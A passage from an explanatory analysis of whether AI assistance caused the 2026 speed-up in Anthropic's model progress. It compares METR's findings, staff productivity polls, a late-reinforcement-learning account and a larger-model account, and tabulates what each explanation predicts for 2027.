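The central figure agrees with estimates made in other ways. Kwa's calculation from lines of code implied that research at Anthropic was going about 1.7 times as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The report also said that the company was less confident in this than before because its tests had become too easy for its models. METR, which also read a private version, thought the public report understated the acceleration.

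Staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under the rule Kwa used, 12 times the labour with the same compute would make research almost four times as fast. The index shows no sign of a gain that large, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

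METR is more certain that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because it is confident that Anthropic's wasn't growing any faster than before. Training compute was still growing, so it may well explain much of the progress in both periods, but not why progress sped up. METR's statement covers only training. Anthropic also rented a great deal of extra computing power in 2026, which could have contributed if some of it went to experiments.

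METR also looked for obstacles that might soon stop the acceleration, and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis, so outsiders can't assess it. The finding is evidence against the view that text is about to run out, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't show that all inputs are equally plentiful, because progress can continue for years while one input limits its speed.

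### The argument that Anthropic was late to reinforcement learning

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, explains the acceleration without assuming that AI helped cause it. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, in which scores on its index grew about 90 percent faster from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into RL. The blogger points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

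OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their speed only once. If AI assistance had doubled it again after RL, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. Anthropic therefore probably got the same benefit from RL as OpenAI, about a year and a half later. Anthropic was progressing slightly faster to begin with, so it is now slightly faster than OpenAI and has caught up with it.

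OpenAI's recent record supports this argument. Its researchers use agents heavily, and those agents are about as capable as Anthropic's. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, but OpenAI's index has sped up by less than a fifth. The best counterargument is that most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents may be too recent to have affected its released models.

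Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fits this account less well. It was released in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration began. It scored 10.5 points higher on the AECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out eight months earlier, a rate of about 15 points a year. Dividing the current trend of about 29 points a year by METR's figure of 1.9 also gives about 15 for the rate before the acceleration. So the arrival of reasoning didn't speed Anthropic up. The blogger could reply that the relevant date is when Anthropic began using RL on a large scale, which outsiders don't know.

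METR saw the company's records on RL and still concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It partly agrees with the rival account, because it thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

This is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's description of Anthropic's growth since the break as roughly a straight line. If AI's contribution rose from little to 80 percent of the increase while the increase itself stayed the same, the contribution of other causes must have shrunk at about the same rate. That could happen if they were one-time improvements, such as better use of RL or a larger model, but it would be a coincidence. Otherwise, either AI's share is smaller than METR thinks, or the line is bending upwards and the data are too noisy to show it.

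Another test could separate the two accounts. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL had not focused on this kind of work. If late RL explains Anthropic's acceleration, its models' progress should also have sped up less on WeirdML than on coding with tools. If AI assistance explains it, scores should have risen more evenly, because assistance could speed up every part of development, including pretraining.

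### The part played by a larger model

Anthropic's best scores in 2026 also came from a larger class of model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives several explanations for the unusually high scores of Claude Mythos Preview that don't involve faster research. The scores might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. An increase that large brings forward progress that would have come later, and the company can't repeat it every few months.

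Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research rather than to AI, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*. It had interviewed the people involved, who said the models available at the time gave them no significant help. Zvi thinks Anthropic had worked out how to make a model of that size worth training. He also discusses a calculation by Naam in which Mythos only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Zvi replies that Claude models had always scored low on the index relative to their ability, so if they no longer do, Anthropic's own trend really has changed.

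A single jump can distort a trend. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year and, halfway through one year, releases a larger model that adds 6 points at once. It gains 21 points that year, which looks like 1.4 times its usual pace, although its research never sped up. The next year it gains 15 points again. If its research had also become 1.63 times as fast after the jump, it would have gained about 26 points in the first year, or 1.7 times the usual rate.

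dprkay (2026) proposed something close to that second case in *dprkay's Shortform*, after having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart. A jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the points quite well. If growth had returned to the old rate after the jump, the unreleased models would have scored lower than they did. The analysis relies on a published chart, and on so few models that moving one or two points could change the slope. Still, it is a sensible compromise to attribute part of the measured acceleration to a better base model and the rest to faster research.

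METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out this explanation. Anthropic could have trained one much larger model without its compute growing faster than the long-run trend, especially if it had used less of its available compute on earlier models. It could also have found a way to train a larger model efficiently, which would count as better algorithms. In either case the jump was real but wouldn't show that research was getting faster.

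### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The explanations overlap, and several are probably partly right. They do make different predictions about what will happen if the companies carry on as they are:

| Explanation | Company | What should happen in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of research | Both | Anthropic's growth rises above twice its old rate, and OpenAI's index speeds up too |
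| Long research and compute investment | OpenAI | Loss keeps falling quickly as long as the investment continues, even if agents stop improving |
| Catching up after a stall | OpenAI | The fall in loss becomes much slower |
| Measurement artefact | OpenAI | Loss on other kinds of text shows a gentler fall, with no sharp bend in 2026 |
| RL arrived late | Anthropic | Growth stays at about twice the old rate but doesn't rise further |
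| A jump in model size | Anthropic | Growth drops until a still larger base model arrives |

OpenAI's loss should provide the earliest evidence. At 0.15 a year, its best loss would fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks and to 0.68 in four months. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities in that range. At METR's older rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would take 16 months. A slowdown would be ambiguous, however, because OpenAI may be getting close to the lowest possible loss. Pachocki points out that small improvements would then bring larger gains in ability than before.

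Anthropic's best score in Kaplan's December article was 186.3, for an internal model. Lifland compares this with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. According to a reply to the post, a model continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached 185 by mid-November, so the new score fits a steady trend. If the index keeps rising by 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model will score about 215 in December 2027. It would reach about 211 at 1.63 times the old rate, and about 202 at the old rate. Scores of 215 and 211 are too close to tell apart, but either would be clearly different from 202. A score well above 215 would support the view that AI is speeding up its own development. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on the research that Claude leads and finds nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

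Anthropic's own precautions will make the results harder to interpret. Besides postponing its next pretraining run to January, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches. The wait should have little effect. If a better model arrives every 58 days, the average gap between Opus releases in 2026, researchers will be using the previous model about a quarter of the time. If each new model makes research 10 percent faster than the last, the wait slows research by only about 2.4 percent.

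The postponed pretraining run is a better test, because most of Anthropic's releases until about September 2027 would have to use base models it already has. If those releases gained only 15 points a year, the larger base model would look like the main cause of the acceleration in 2026. If they kept gaining 29 points a year, most of the acceleration would have to be due to later training and the research behind it.
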